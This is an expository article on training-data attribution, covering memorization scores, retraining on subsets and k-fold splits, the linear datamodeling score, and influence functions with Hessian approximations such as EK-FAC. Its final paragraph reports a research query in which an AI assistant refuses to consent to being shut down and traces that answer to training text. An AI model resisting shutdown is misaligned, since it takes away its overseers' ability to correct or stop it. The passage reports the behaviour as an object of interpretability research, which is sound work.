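# Estimating the effect of training examples with influence functions, TracIn and optimizer discrepancy, and what it costs

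## What it means to measure the effect of a training example

Training-data attribution estimates how much individual training examples changed what a machine-learning model does. A program that recognises animals in photographs may get one picture right thanks to thousands of similar pictures in its training set, another right thanks to a single one, and a third wrong because somebody mislabelled a training picture. Attribution methods give each training example a number for how much it contributed to such a result. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that attribution can be used, among other things, to detect test material that leaked into the training set and to diagnose model failures. They also hope it can show which data to filter out before training the next model.

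*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the field to the study of outliers in linear regression. One bad data point can shift a least-squares line arbitrarily far, so statisticians looked for such points by refitting the line without each point in turn. Refitting a line takes little compute. Most of the field's methods exist because this approach is harder to apply to neural networks. Retraining a network can take anything from minutes to months, and two training runs on identical data usually produce different networks.

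### How a classifier learns from its examples

Suppose a small neural network sorts colour photographs into 100 classes, one of which is "tiger". CIFAR-100, a standard dataset for this task, has 50,000 training images, 500 for each class. The network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called its *parameters* and written together as θ. A toy network has hundreds of thousands of parameters, and a large language model has billions. For any image, the network computes a probability for each class, and the *loss* ℓ measures how badly those probabilities fit the image's label. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. If the network assigns "tiger" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a tiger, the loss is about 0.1. If it assigns 0.1, the loss is about 2.3.

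Training lowers the average loss by many small adjustments. For one image and one parameter, calculus gives a slope: how fast the loss on that image would rise if the parameter went up a little. The list of these slopes for all parameters is the image's *parameter gradient*, ∇ℓ(z, θ), where z stands for the image together with its label. It is exactly as long as the list of parameters. Moving every parameter a little against its slope makes the loss on that image fall. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) repeats this move with a small random group of images, a *batch*:

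θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ × (average of ∇ℓ(z, θₜ) over the images z in batch t)

The *learning rate* η sets the length of the step. One pass through the whole training set is an *epoch*. With batches of 100, an epoch on 50,000 images takes 500 steps, and training often lasts dozens or hundreds of epochs. Engineers periodically save a copy of the parameters, called a *checkpoint*.

All the training images affect the same parameters. A step that lowers the loss on one tiger photograph also shifts the network's output on other tigers, on leopards and, very slightly, on bicycles, and every later step starts from the changed parameters. By the end of training, no separate part of the network holds that photograph's contribution. Measuring it requires a comparison, because it can't be read off the finished parameters.

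### Two trainings, with and without

Train the network on the full set, then train it again without photograph i, and look at how the two networks differ on some photograph j. Hammoudeh and Lowd write this *leave-one-out* effect as a difference of losses:

effect of i on j = ℓ(zⱼ, θ trained without i) − ℓ(zⱼ, θ trained with i)

A positive value means that photograph i lowered the loss on j. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, call an example that lowers the loss a proponent and one that raises it an opponent. (Much of the later literature cites the first author as Pruthi.)

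The trouble with a single pair of networks is chance. SGD starts from random parameters and draws its batches in random order, so the two networks would differ on j even if photograph i had stayed in both times. More careful definitions compare averages over many trainings. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set two of them side by side. For a training set D and two different examples i and j, the *cross-influence* of i on j is

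xinf(i, j) = Pr[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ, f trained on D] − Pr[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ, f trained on D without i]

Here x is an image, y is its label and f(x) is the class that the trained network f assigns to it. The probability is taken over the randomness of training. If 80% of the networks trained with photograph i classify j correctly, compared with 60% of those trained without it, the cross-influence is 0.2.

Put i in the place of j and the formula gives *self-influence*, the effect of an example on the model's result for that same example:

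mem(i) = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, f trained on D] − Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, f trained on D without i]

This is computer scientist Vitaly Feldman's *memorization score*, the standard form of self-influence. A score of 1 means that every network trained on the example reproduces its label and no network trained without it does. "Memorization" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use, because the score is based on how often networks reproduce the label and doesn't imply that they store a copy of the picture.

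Both quantities depend not only on the photograph but also on the network's design, the training algorithm and everything else in D. For example, if the training set contains the same photograph twice, deleting one copy changes almost nothing, so each copy scores near zero however much the pair matters. Garima and colleagues consider this a weakness of leave-one-out comparisons. In *SoK*, a systematic review of memorization research, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) report an argument for the opposite view, that insensitivity to duplicates is what makes leave-one-out suitable for measuring the memorization of rare data. Each view is right for its own purpose, because an engineer has to find the pair to explain a prediction but can ignore it when looking for rare data.

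### An orange tiger and a white tiger

Kim, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization*, use the example of a tiger class with a few white tigers and a great many orange ones. The percentages here are invented to illustrate a real pattern. Of the networks trained with a particular photograph of an orange tiger, perhaps 98% label it "tiger". Of those trained without it, perhaps 97% do, because hundreds of other orange tigers remain in the training set. The photograph's memorization score is the difference, 0.01. For a photograph of a white tiger, the figures might be 95% and 25%, giving a score of 0.70, because little else in the training set connects a white animal with that label.

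A wrong label raises the score just as a rare subject does. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a photograph of a cat labeled "chair". A network trained on this photograph can learn to predict "chair" for it, but a network trained only on the other images would have no basis for that prediction. The score is near 1 because the formula checks predictions against the label in the dataset, even when that label is wrong.

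In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated the scores for real image collections and inspected the images. Some images with scores near 0 were clearly typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. High scores were also common, with about 32% of the training images in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, scoring 0.3 or above.

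Kim and colleagues found that the choice of training algorithm also affects the scores. Among the CIFAR-100 tiger images, odd, noisy ones, such as a tiger with shiny paws on a pitch-black background, scored high under both of the algorithms they compared. Unusual but good images (close-ups of heads, tigers in water and groups of tigers) tended to score higher under one algorithm than under the other.

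### Three questions and the output each one needs

To find out which training examples caused a model to misclassify a photograph, an engineer needs a column of cross-influences, one for each training example. For n training examples and m test examples, these columns form a table with n rows and m columns. Feldman and Zhang estimated such tables and picked out the pairs in which a memorized training image had an influence of at least 0.15 on a test image of the same class. In CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 pairs covering 888 test images, and 774 of those test images depended that strongly on just one training image. When they retrained without the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the affected test images fell from about 72% to 45%. Influences above 0.4 are less interesting than they look, because they almost always joined near-duplicates or photographs from the same series.

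Work on privacy and label errors involves another question, *which examples the model memorized*. Answering it requires only one number per training example, its self-influence, and no test examples. These numbers form the diagonal of a table whose rows and columns are both the training examples, so *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) gets them from a method built to compute the whole table. But a method that yields only one number per example cannot identify the training image behind a particular prediction, however accurate the number is.

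Deciding *which examples are worth keeping* also calls for one number per example, but using the memorization score for this is risky. The white tiger and the cat labelled "chair" may well have similar scores, yet deleting the white tiger lowers accuracy on other white tigers, while deleting the mislabelled cat does no harm. Usynin and colleagues describe useful rare examples and mislabelled ones as statistically indistinguishable at training time. The difference appears only in their cross-influence on test examples, so telling them apart requires the table.

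On average, memorized examples improve accuracy more than random ones do. When Feldman and Zhang removed the memorized 32% of ImageNet, accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 when they removed the same number of random images. But a score designed for pruning can work without measuring memorization. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) reports a score, computed a few epochs into training, that let researchers remove half the training set of CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, with a slight gain in test accuracy.

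Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that most influence methods are meant to find *necessary* examples, those whose removal would hurt the model even if all the others stayed, whereas pruning a training set requires a *sufficient* set, one that can stand in for the whole. For example, no single orange tiger is necessary, but a training set without any orange tigers would be poor. A low score therefore means that an example is redundant while the rest of the data stays in place, which doesn't justify deleting all the low-scoring examples together.

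### What the names cover

In the strict sense, an *influence function* is a tool from robust statistics that *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) credits to Frank Hampel's 1974 work. It estimates, without retraining, how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more in the training loss. The calculation needs the *Hessian*, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. Garima and colleagues' method, TracIn, instead adds up products of parameter gradients during training, without using the Hessian.

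Papers still often classify TracIn as an influence function. *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks* (2022) chooses TracIn "as opposed to other influence functions", and *Integrated Influence* (2025) presents it as an extension of the influence function. Garima and colleagues themselves treat influence functions as a competing method and test TracIn against them.

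The strict usage is worth keeping because influence functions and TracIn measure different things. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example and retraining the model. TracIn divides the fall in a test example's loss over the course of training among the training examples.

An experiment by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, shows how much such differences can matter. They trained a classifier on small pictures of clothing, using a model simple enough to have a single best solution, so that they could compute reference effects accurately under several definitions. They then ranked the training examples by the effect of one extra gradient step, which TracIn builds on, and again by the inverse-Hessian response that defines an influence function. The two rankings were nearly uncorrelated. Replacing the loss on the test image with the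 network's raw output score for a class also changed the ranking. Two attribution methods can therefore disagree even when each estimates its own quantity accurately.

*Optimizer discrepancy* measures how much a model trained with SGD differs on each training example from one trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an optimizer that favours flat regions of the loss. It is a *proxy* for the memorization score, meant to rank examples in the same way while using less compute. It gives one number per training example rather than a table, so it doesn't show which examples caused a given prediction.

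| Method | Output | Uses the Hessian | Training runs | Parameter gradient of each example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Table or one number per example | No | Many | No |
| Influence functions | Table or one number per example | Yes | One | Yes |
| TracIn | Table or one number per example | No | One, with saved checkpoints | Yes |
| Optimizer discrepancy | One number per example | No | Two | No |

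The last two columns list the main computing requirements. Retraining follows the definitions directly, but every change to the training set requires a new model, and several models if random variation between runs is not to hide the effect. *Concept Influence* (2026) calls leave-one-out computationally prohibitive even for small models. Influence functions and TracIn avoid the extra training runs but need the parameter gradient of each training example. Ordinary training needs only the average of these gradients over a batch, and discards it after the step. An attribution method has to compute each gradient separately, and either store it as a vector as long as the model's parameter list or recompute it for each new question.

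## Measuring the effect by retraining: leave-one-out, k-fold and random subsets

Retraining works for any type of model. The compute it takes depends on how many networks must be trained, and that number depends mostly on whether each network is used to estimate the effect of one example or of all of them.

### Leave-one-out

If training on the same data always gave the same result, leave-one-out on n examples would take n + 1 networks, one trained on the full set and one for each example left out. Neural networks also need repeated runs to average out chance differences.

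To estimate how many networks each example needs, suppose a share p of the networks trained without photograph i label it correctly. Each network's result is 1 (right) or 0 (wrong), with variance p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. The average over R networks has a variance of at most 0.25/R, so reducing its standard deviation s to 0.1 takes up to 25 networks. This number grows as 1/s², and every example needs its own set, so n examples require on the order of n/s² networks.

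For n = 50,000 examples and an error of s = 0.1, n/s² is 5 million trainings. The factor of 0.25 lowers this to 1.25 million, plus some networks trained on the full set, which all the examples share. Feldman and Zhang needed about four hours on one GPU to train a ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-100. At that speed, one GPU would need about 570 years for 1.25 million trainings. An error of 0.1 is small enough to pick out a white tiger with a score of 0.70, but too large to tell an orange tiger's 0.01 from zero. Halving the error quadruples the number of trainings.

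Researchers therefore tend to use leave-one-out on a small sample of examples. *LoRIF* (2026), for example, tested 50 text sequences picked at random from a training set of 1,024 for the language model GPT2-small. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on the full set and 50 models with one of these 50 sequences missing, which made 2,550 runs. Models with the same seed shared their starting parameters and batch order, to reduce the differences due to chance. Testing all 1,024 sequences this way would have taken 51,250 runs.

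### One set of networks for every example

Feldman and Zhang avoid the factor n by leaving out many examples at once, with a different random selection each time. If a network trains on 35,000 of 50,000 images, it counts as a "with" network for those 35,000 and as a "without" network for the other 15,000. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw t random subsets of the training set, each containing m examples.
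2. Train one network on each subset and record which training and test images it labels correctly.
3. For a training image i, find the share of networks trained with i that label i correctly, and subtract the share of networks trained without i that do so. The result estimates the memorization score of i.
4. For the cross-influence of i on a test image j, make the same subtraction with the shares that label j correctly.

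They set m to 70% of the training set. Larger subsets come closer to the full dataset but leave fewer networks trained without any given image. They trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100, 4,000 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 2,000 for ImageNet. With 4,000 networks, each image is in about 2,800 training sets and missing from about 1,200. The variance of its score is then at most 0.25/2,800 + 0.25/1,200, so the standard deviation is at most about 0.017. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so reaching a given precision takes no more networks for a million images than for 50,000.

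Reaching an error of 0.1 would take only about 120 networks. Feldman and Zhang used thousands because they were looking for rare, strong links between training and test images. CIFAR-100 has 5 million pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class. With an error of 0.1, about 7% of unrelated pairs would pass their threshold of 0.15 by chance, at least for test images that the networks classify correctly half the time. That could add hundreds of thousands of false pairs to the thousand or so real ones. As a check, they ran the search twice, each time with a separate set of 2,000 networks. The searches found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each list were also in the other.

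Ranking examples by memorization alone is easier. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) trained 400 language models on random subsets and compared the rankings from separate groups of models. With 96 models per group, the rankings already agreed closely.

Retraining still takes a lot of computation. At four hours each, 4,000 CIFAR-100 networks take about 16,000 GPU-hours. Each ImageNet network took about 50 hours on eight GPUs, so 2,000 of them took about 800,000 GPU-hours. Analyzing another test image takes much less computation because, as Hammoudeh and Lowd point out, anyone who has kept the networks can run the image through each of them once and get the influence of every training example on it.

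Feldman and Zhang also tried training one network on all of CIFAR-100, freezing everything but its last layer, and retraining only that layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it failed to detect memorization. Only 38 training images scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The frozen layers had already learned from every image, including those left out of the subset, and had placed the unusual ones close to other members of their class.

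### What the networks showed about rare examples

Feldman and Zhang ran these experiments to test Feldman's theory of why networks memorize. The theory assumes that a class consists of many subpopulations, such as white tigers or tigers in water, and that a large part of the data belongs to rare ones, which form the *long tail*. A rare subpopulation may have a single example in the training set, and a learner can't tell that example from a labelling error. To do well on the rare subpopulations, it has to memorize both the rare examples and the mislabelled ones.

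If the theory is right, many test images should each depend on one memorized training image. In ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in which a training image strongly affected a test image. These pairs covered 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 depended strongly on just one training image. MNIST, which has little variation among its digits and thousands of examples per class, had only 35 such pairs.

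On CIFAR-100, retraining without the training images in the 1,015 pairs lowered accuracy on the whole test set from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the loss, 2.4 of the 2.5 percentage points, was on the 888 test images in those pairs. Removing the training images therefore barely changed accuracy on the rest of the test set, as the theory predicts for lone members of rare subpopulations. The result is also good evidence that the estimates work, because the effect appeared in new networks and on the test images that the estimates had identified.

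The findings don't seem specific to ResNet50. Three other architectures gave similar sets of memorized images and strong pairs, and the estimates differed more between architectures with larger differences in accuracy.

### Dividing the data into k parts

*K-fold retraining* also reuses its networks, but divides the data more evenly. Shuffle the training set, split it into k equal parts, and train k networks, each on everything except one part. This round gives every example one "without" result and k − 1 "with" results. After R rounds, with a new shuffle each time, an example has R "without" results and (k − 1)R "with" results. If the runs are independent and each outcome is simply right or wrong, the variance of the score is at most

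0.25/R + 0.25/((k − 1)R) = 0.25·k/((k − 1)R)

A standard deviation of 0.1 means a variance of 0.01, which takes R = 25k/(k − 1) rounds. With k = 2 that is 50 rounds of two networks, or 100 trainings. With k = 5 it is 32 rounds and 160 trainings, and with k = 10 it is 28 rounds and 280 trainings. A larger k takes more trainings because each round still gives only one "without" result, and the extra networks in the round only add "with" results, which are already plentiful.

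van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, used ten rounds of ten parts, or 100 trainings, for each score. Their models generate images and have no labels to get right, so they compared the logarithm of the probability that a model gives an image with and without that image in training. In one case, a handwritten digit had a log-probability of about −178 when it was missing and −97 when it was present, which is about average for that digit. The models treated it as a far outlier until they had trained on it. The limit of 0.25 doesn't apply to log-probabilities. For right-or-wrong outcomes, ten rounds of ten parts would leave an error of up to 0.17.

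Hammoudeh and Lowd consider repeated k-fold functionally equivalent to Feldman and Zhang's random subsets. Splitting the data into ten parts corresponds to training on subsets of 90%, and splitting it into two corresponds to subsets of 50%. Unlike random subsets, k-fold guarantees that every example is left out equally often, which is useful when there are only a few dozen rounds.

### What leaves together with the example

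Setting k = 2 takes the least compute, but it removes half of the data along with the example. Suppose a network labels two nearly identical photographs of a white tiger correctly if it has trained on either one, and gets both wrong otherwise. As with exact duplicates, leave-one-out gives each photograph a score of 0. In k-fold, the two photographs fall into the same part in about one round out of k, and the network trained without that part gets them wrong only in those rounds. Each photograph's score is therefore about 1/k, or 1/2 when k = 2.

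| Procedure | Share of the data each network trains on | Trainings for s = 0.1, n = 50,000 | Score of each twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | All but one example | About 1.25 million | 0 |
| 10-fold | 90% | 280 | 0.1 |
| 5-fold | 80% | 160 | 0.2 |
| Random subsets of 70% | 70% | About 120 | 0.3 |
| 2-fold | 50% | 100 | 0.5 |

All of these scores are correct, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures what the photograph adds to the rest of the dataset, while 2-fold measures what it would add, on average, to a random half. The difference matters in practice because common image datasets, including CIFAR-100, contain many near-duplicates.

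Small subgroups cause a related problem. With five interchangeable white tigers instead of two, a network fails only if all five are missing. If one is missing, the chance that the other four are missing too is about 1 in 16 at k = 2 and 1 in 10,000 at k = 10. In 28 rounds of 10-fold, all five will probably never be missing together, so they will all look unmemorized even though the network needs at least one of them. At k = 2 they are regularly missing together, but then each tiger's score includes the effect of losing the whole group.

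Training on less data also produces less accurate networks. Feldman and Zhang's networks averaged 72.3% accuracy when trained on 70% of CIFAR-100, compared with about 76% when trained on the full set. With k = 2, each network trains on only about 250 images per class. An example with many similar examples in the full dataset has fewer in half of it, so its score will tend to rise.

Each run should have its own random seed, because otherwise the effect of a single seed is present in every comparison. How much the scores vary between seeds is also a test of their reliability. Each round should reshuffle the examples into new parts, so that the effects of both the seed and the partition average out. A fixed partition leaves out the same examples together every time, which makes it useless for cross-influence. With k = 10 and 50,000 images, the same networks lack all 5,000 images in a part, so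 all 5,000 get exactly the same estimated effect on a given test image.

As Hammoudeh and Lowd note, subset retraining estimates an example's effect on the training procedure as a whole, not on one particular network, because it averages over many networks. An engineer who wants to know why a deployed network made a certain mistake learns only what networks trained the same way usually do.

### Retraining without the hardest examples

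Training a large model even 100 times takes a lot of compute. In *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024) used 100 models trained on different data to get reference scores for language models with about 7 billion parameters. They trained each model for only one epoch and adjusted just 0.29% of the parameters, but the whole study, with five combinations of model and dataset, still took 10,961 GPU-hours.

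Fewer runs are enough if the question is about a dataset as a whole. Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, trained networks to detect prostate tumours, some on infrared images of tissue and others on ordinary colour images of the same tissue after staining. The networks did worse on infrared, and the researchers wanted to know whether memorization was to blame. They had 9,639 image patches from 14 patients and divided the patients at random into 70% for training and 30% for testing, 15 times over. (They call these divisions folds, although the test sets overlap, unlike the parts in k-fold.)

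For each division, Oh and colleagues ranked the training patches by difficulty, using a quick-to-compute score that combined measures such as how late a network learned a patch and how often it later forgot it. They then removed the hardest 5% together, retrained, and compared accuracy on those patches before and after. At one run each, this takes 30 trainings per image type. Memorization was 4.9 percentage points higher for the stained images, so it doesn't explain why infrared did worse. Removing the hard patches raised test accuracy on infrared by 2.36 points, which they attribute to misleading patterns shared by many patches.

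The saving depends on the paper's stated assumption that the other 95% of patches are either not memorized or memorized about equally in both image types. The method gives only an average for each image type, not scores for single patches. Hard patches may well resemble each other, and Hammoudeh and Lowd report that removing a related group usually has a larger effect than the sum of its members' separate effects. The 2.36-point gain is also small compared with the uncertainty in the infrared networks' test accuracy, which is about 5 points either way. The comparison between image types is more convincing than either number alone, because both types went through the same procedure on the same tissue.

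### Testing an estimator also takes retraining

Methods that estimate influence without retraining still have to face a test against retrained networks. The usual one is the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS). It measures how well an attribution method predicts the results of training on random subsets, typically halves of the data. For a subset S and a test example q, there are two quantities:

- G(S), the prediction: the sum of the attribution scores, with respect to q, of all the examples in S.
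- F(S), the actual result: the model's average output on q over many trainings on S, for example a measure of its confidence in the correct class.

The LDS is the Spearman correlation between G(S) and F(S) across the subsets, averaged over the test examples. Spearman correlation compares two rankings, so the LDS is 1 if the method always puts the subsets in the right order and about 0 if its order is no better than random.

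The number of training runs is the number of subsets times the number of seeds per subset. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trained 40 networks on each of 300 subsets of CIFAR-10, or 12,000 networks. For each of two language tasks, they also fine-tuned 20 models on each of 400 subsets, or 16,000 models across the two tasks. Most evaluations are smaller. For *Bergson* (2026), a software library for attribution, the developers compared four methods on 50 test texts using 400 retrained copies of GPT-2.

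Having too few seeds makes every method look worse than it is. If λ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets, then averaging R seeds per subset shrinks the ordinary (Pearson) correlation to

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Vary and colleagues estimated a median λ of 3.43 for CIFAR-10, where randomness in training changed the output much more than swapping half of the data did. At that λ, even a perfect attribution method would get a correlation of only about 0.77 with the usual five seeds. For the language tasks, λ was 0.19 and 0.39, and a perfect method would get at least 0.96. The language models all start from the same pretrained parameters, which probably accounts for much of the difference. LDS values are therefore hard to compare across datasets.

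Two networks per subset are enough to estimate λ, so Vary and colleagues could correct for the noise instead of averaging it out. They reproduced the five-seed LDS with two to five times fewer retrainings. They also corrected a separate bias that comes from using few subsets, after which 32 subsets worked as well as 96 on CIFAR-10.

Another way to reduce the compute is to run the test on a smaller dataset, but this can inflate the scores. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) computed the LDS for training sets of several sizes drawn from CIFAR-10, and every method tested scored higher on the smaller ones. A high score on a few thousand images is therefore weak evidence that a method will do well on 50,000.

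The LDS also can't fully show how examples work together, because its predictions are sums. If two groups of examples teach the same fact, either is enough, and adding the second changes little. But a sum credits the second group with as much as it would contribute alone. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) builds a case like this from eight groups of facts, two of which teach the same relation. It gets exact reference values for the joint effects by training a small model on all 256 combinations of the groups for each of three seeds. Each additional group would double the number of training runs.

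## Estimating removal from the trained model with influence functions

An influence function uses only one trained network to estimate the effect of removing a photograph from the training data. It calculates how fast the best parameters shift when the photograph counts slightly less in the training loss, then extends that rate to full removal. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought this calculation from statistics to neural networks.

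### The derivation

Write R(θ) for the average loss over the n training examples and θ̂ for the parameters that minimize it.

1. Give example i a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes R(θ) + ε·ℓ(zᵢ, θ). Call the new minimum θ(ε). Ordinary training corresponds to ε = 0. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removal corresponds to ε = −1/n.
2. At a minimum all slopes are zero, so ∇R(θ(ε)) + ε·∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ(ε)) = 0 for every ε.
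3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε at ε = 0. The result is H·(dθ/dε) + ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ̂) = 0, where H is the Hessian of R. Hence dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ̂).
4. Multiply by −1/n to get the change in parameters from removing the example, (1/n)·H⁻¹∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ̂).
5. Take the product of this change with the test example's gradient, multiplying entry by entry and adding up:

effect of i on j ≈ (1/n) · ∇ℓ(zⱼ, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ̂)

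As in the leave-one-out definition, a positive value means example i lowered the loss on j. Setting j = i gives an estimate of self-influence.

The factor H⁻¹ accounts for the rest of the training data. For the same gradient, removing an example moves the parameters far where the loss is nearly flat, but only a little where it curves steeply, because there the other examples keep the parameters near their current values. Koh and Liang tested the effect of omitting H⁻¹ on a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image of a 7 then seemed to help with a test image of a 7, although many of them did harm.

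The derivation requires three conditions. The loss must have a single minimum, or θ(ε) isn't well defined. Training must have reached that minimum, or the slopes in step 2 aren't zero. The parameters must also move only a little between ε = 0 and ε = −1/n, or the rate of change at ε = 0 won't predict the whole change well. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters has a single minimum and is easy to train to it. Neural networks usually violate the first two conditions.

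The estimate can be checked by hand for a model with one parameter θ and the loss ½(θ − x)², trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. The average loss is lowest at the mean, θ̂ = 4, and its second derivative is H = 1. At θ̂, the gradient of the loss on the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The estimated change from removing that example is ¼ × (−6) = −1.5, which gives a new mean of 2.5, while the actual mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

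The estimate is too small because it keeps H fixed. With extra weight ε on the 10, the exact minimum is θ(ε) = (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), and the influence function follows the tangent to this curve at ε = 0. But removing the 10 also removes its share of the curvature, so the remaining loss has a second derivative of ¾. Dividing −1.5 by ¾ gives the correct change, −2. For a mean of n numbers, the estimate is too small by a fraction 1/n, which is a quarter here but only 0.002% with 50,000 examples.

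Step 5 adds another approximation because the test loss is also curved. For a test value of 1, the formula predicts a change in loss of 3 × (−1.5) = −4.5, but the actual change is −4, from 4.5 to 0.5.

### Avoiding the full Hessian

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, so p parameters give a p-by-p matrix. For a million parameters, that is 10¹² entries, or about 4 terabytes at four bytes each. Koh and Liang estimate that building and inverting the matrix takes around np² + p³ operations, where n is the number of training examples, which is infeasible for a modern network.

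The formula needs only the product of H⁻¹ with a vector. An engineer studying test photograph j can compute s = H⁻¹∇ℓ(zⱼ, θ̂) once, then find the effect of each training example by taking the dot product of s with that example's gradient and dividing by n. Iterative solvers compute s from many products of the form Hv, where v is a vector. Computing Hv takes about as long as computing a gradient and doesn't require constructing H, because Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v.

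*Conjugate gradient* finds H⁻¹v by searching for the vector t that minimizes ½tᵀHt − vᵀt, which equals H⁻¹v. Each step improves the current guess at t and requires one product of H with a vector. An exact answer can take p steps, but far fewer usually give a good approximation. The method stores only a few vectors of length p, but each step requires a pass through the whole training set.

*LiSSA* (the linear time stochastic second-order algorithm) needs only a random example or small batch per step. It relies on the series

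H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …

where I is the identity matrix. With one parameter and H = 0.5, the series is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which approaches 2, the inverse of 0.5. To apply it to a vector v, start with r₀ = v and repeat rₖ = v + (I − H)rₖ₋₁, estimating H from a new batch each time. The series converges only if the curvature is positive and not too large, so users scale the loss down first. For a logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits, Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps, each step using one digit, and the estimates still matched leave-one-out retraining closely. Deep networks often need thousands of steps too, and both solvers have to start again for every new test example.

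### Damping and the Gauss–Newton approximation

Neural networks have many directions in which the loss is flat or curves downwards. Inverting the Hessian means dividing by the curvature in each direction, so curvature near zero can make the estimated change in that direction very large, and negative curvature reverses its sign. *Damping* adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, replacing H with H + λI. This is equivalent to penalizing any movement away from the current parameters, so it also changes what the formula estimates.

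Damping alone may not be enough. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) found in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that the lowest curvature in a ResNet was about −5, while the damping constant they would normally add was around 0.0001.

The *Gauss–Newton* approximation gets rid of the negative curvature. A network's loss curves for two reasons: the loss is a curved function of the network's outputs, and the outputs are a curved function of the parameters. Gauss–Newton keeps the first kind of curvature and treats the outputs as if they changed linearly with the parameters:

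G = average of JᵀCJ over the training examples

Here J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and C is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. For the usual losses, G has no negative curvature, so G + λI always has an inverse. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes replacing H with G as standard practice. But G is as large as H, so users still need a solver or a more compact form.

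### EK-FAC and language models

*K-FAC* (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates G using much smaller matrices. It ignores interactions between layers, leaving one block of G per layer. A layer with M inputs and P outputs has M × P weights, and the slope for each weight is the input it multiplies times the slope at the output it feeds. K-FAC treats the inputs and output slopes as statistically independent, so it can approximate the block using an M-by-M matrix of average products between inputs and a P-by-P matrix of average products between output slopes. Inverting these two matrices is enough to invert the approximate block. With M = P = 1,000, they have 2 million entries together, while the full block has 10¹².

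*EK-FAC*, the eigenvalue-corrected version, takes the main directions of curvature from K-FAC but measures the curvature along each one directly from the data. This adds M × P numbers, bringing the total in the example to 3 million, three times the number of weights in the layer. Damping adds λ to each measured curvature. The correction is worth the extra storage. In a classification experiment, Hong and Mlodozeniec (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, traced most of K-FAC's error to wrong curvatures. They also found that better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores, which wasn't obvious because many of the derivation's assumptions fail in neural networks.

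| Method | Main storage | Work done once per model | Work for each test example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | p² numbers | Building and inverting H | One matrix–vector product |
| Conjugate gradient | A few vectors of length p | None | Repeated passes over the training set |
| LiSSA | A few vectors of length p | Choosing the scale | Often thousands of Hessian–vector products on batches |
| EK-FAC | M² + P² + MP numbers per layer | Fitting the matrices and curvatures | A few matrix multiplications per layer |

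All four methods still need the parameter gradient of every training example under consideration.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC to analyze language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Until then, the largest models anyone had studied with influence functions had 300 million. They fitted the EK-FAC matrices once per model, so preparing each new query (a prompt together with the model's answer) took little compute. The bottleneck was then computing the training gradients. Doing this for the whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, so they searched samples, typically of at least 10 million text sequences, and used each gradient for many queries.

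One query was an answer in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential sequences shared little with the answer beyond words such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a passage of fiction in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. Even so, no single sequence seemed to explain an answer. On the paper's scale, an influence of 1 means that adding another copy of the sequence would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. Among the influences plotted for eight queries, values above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1.

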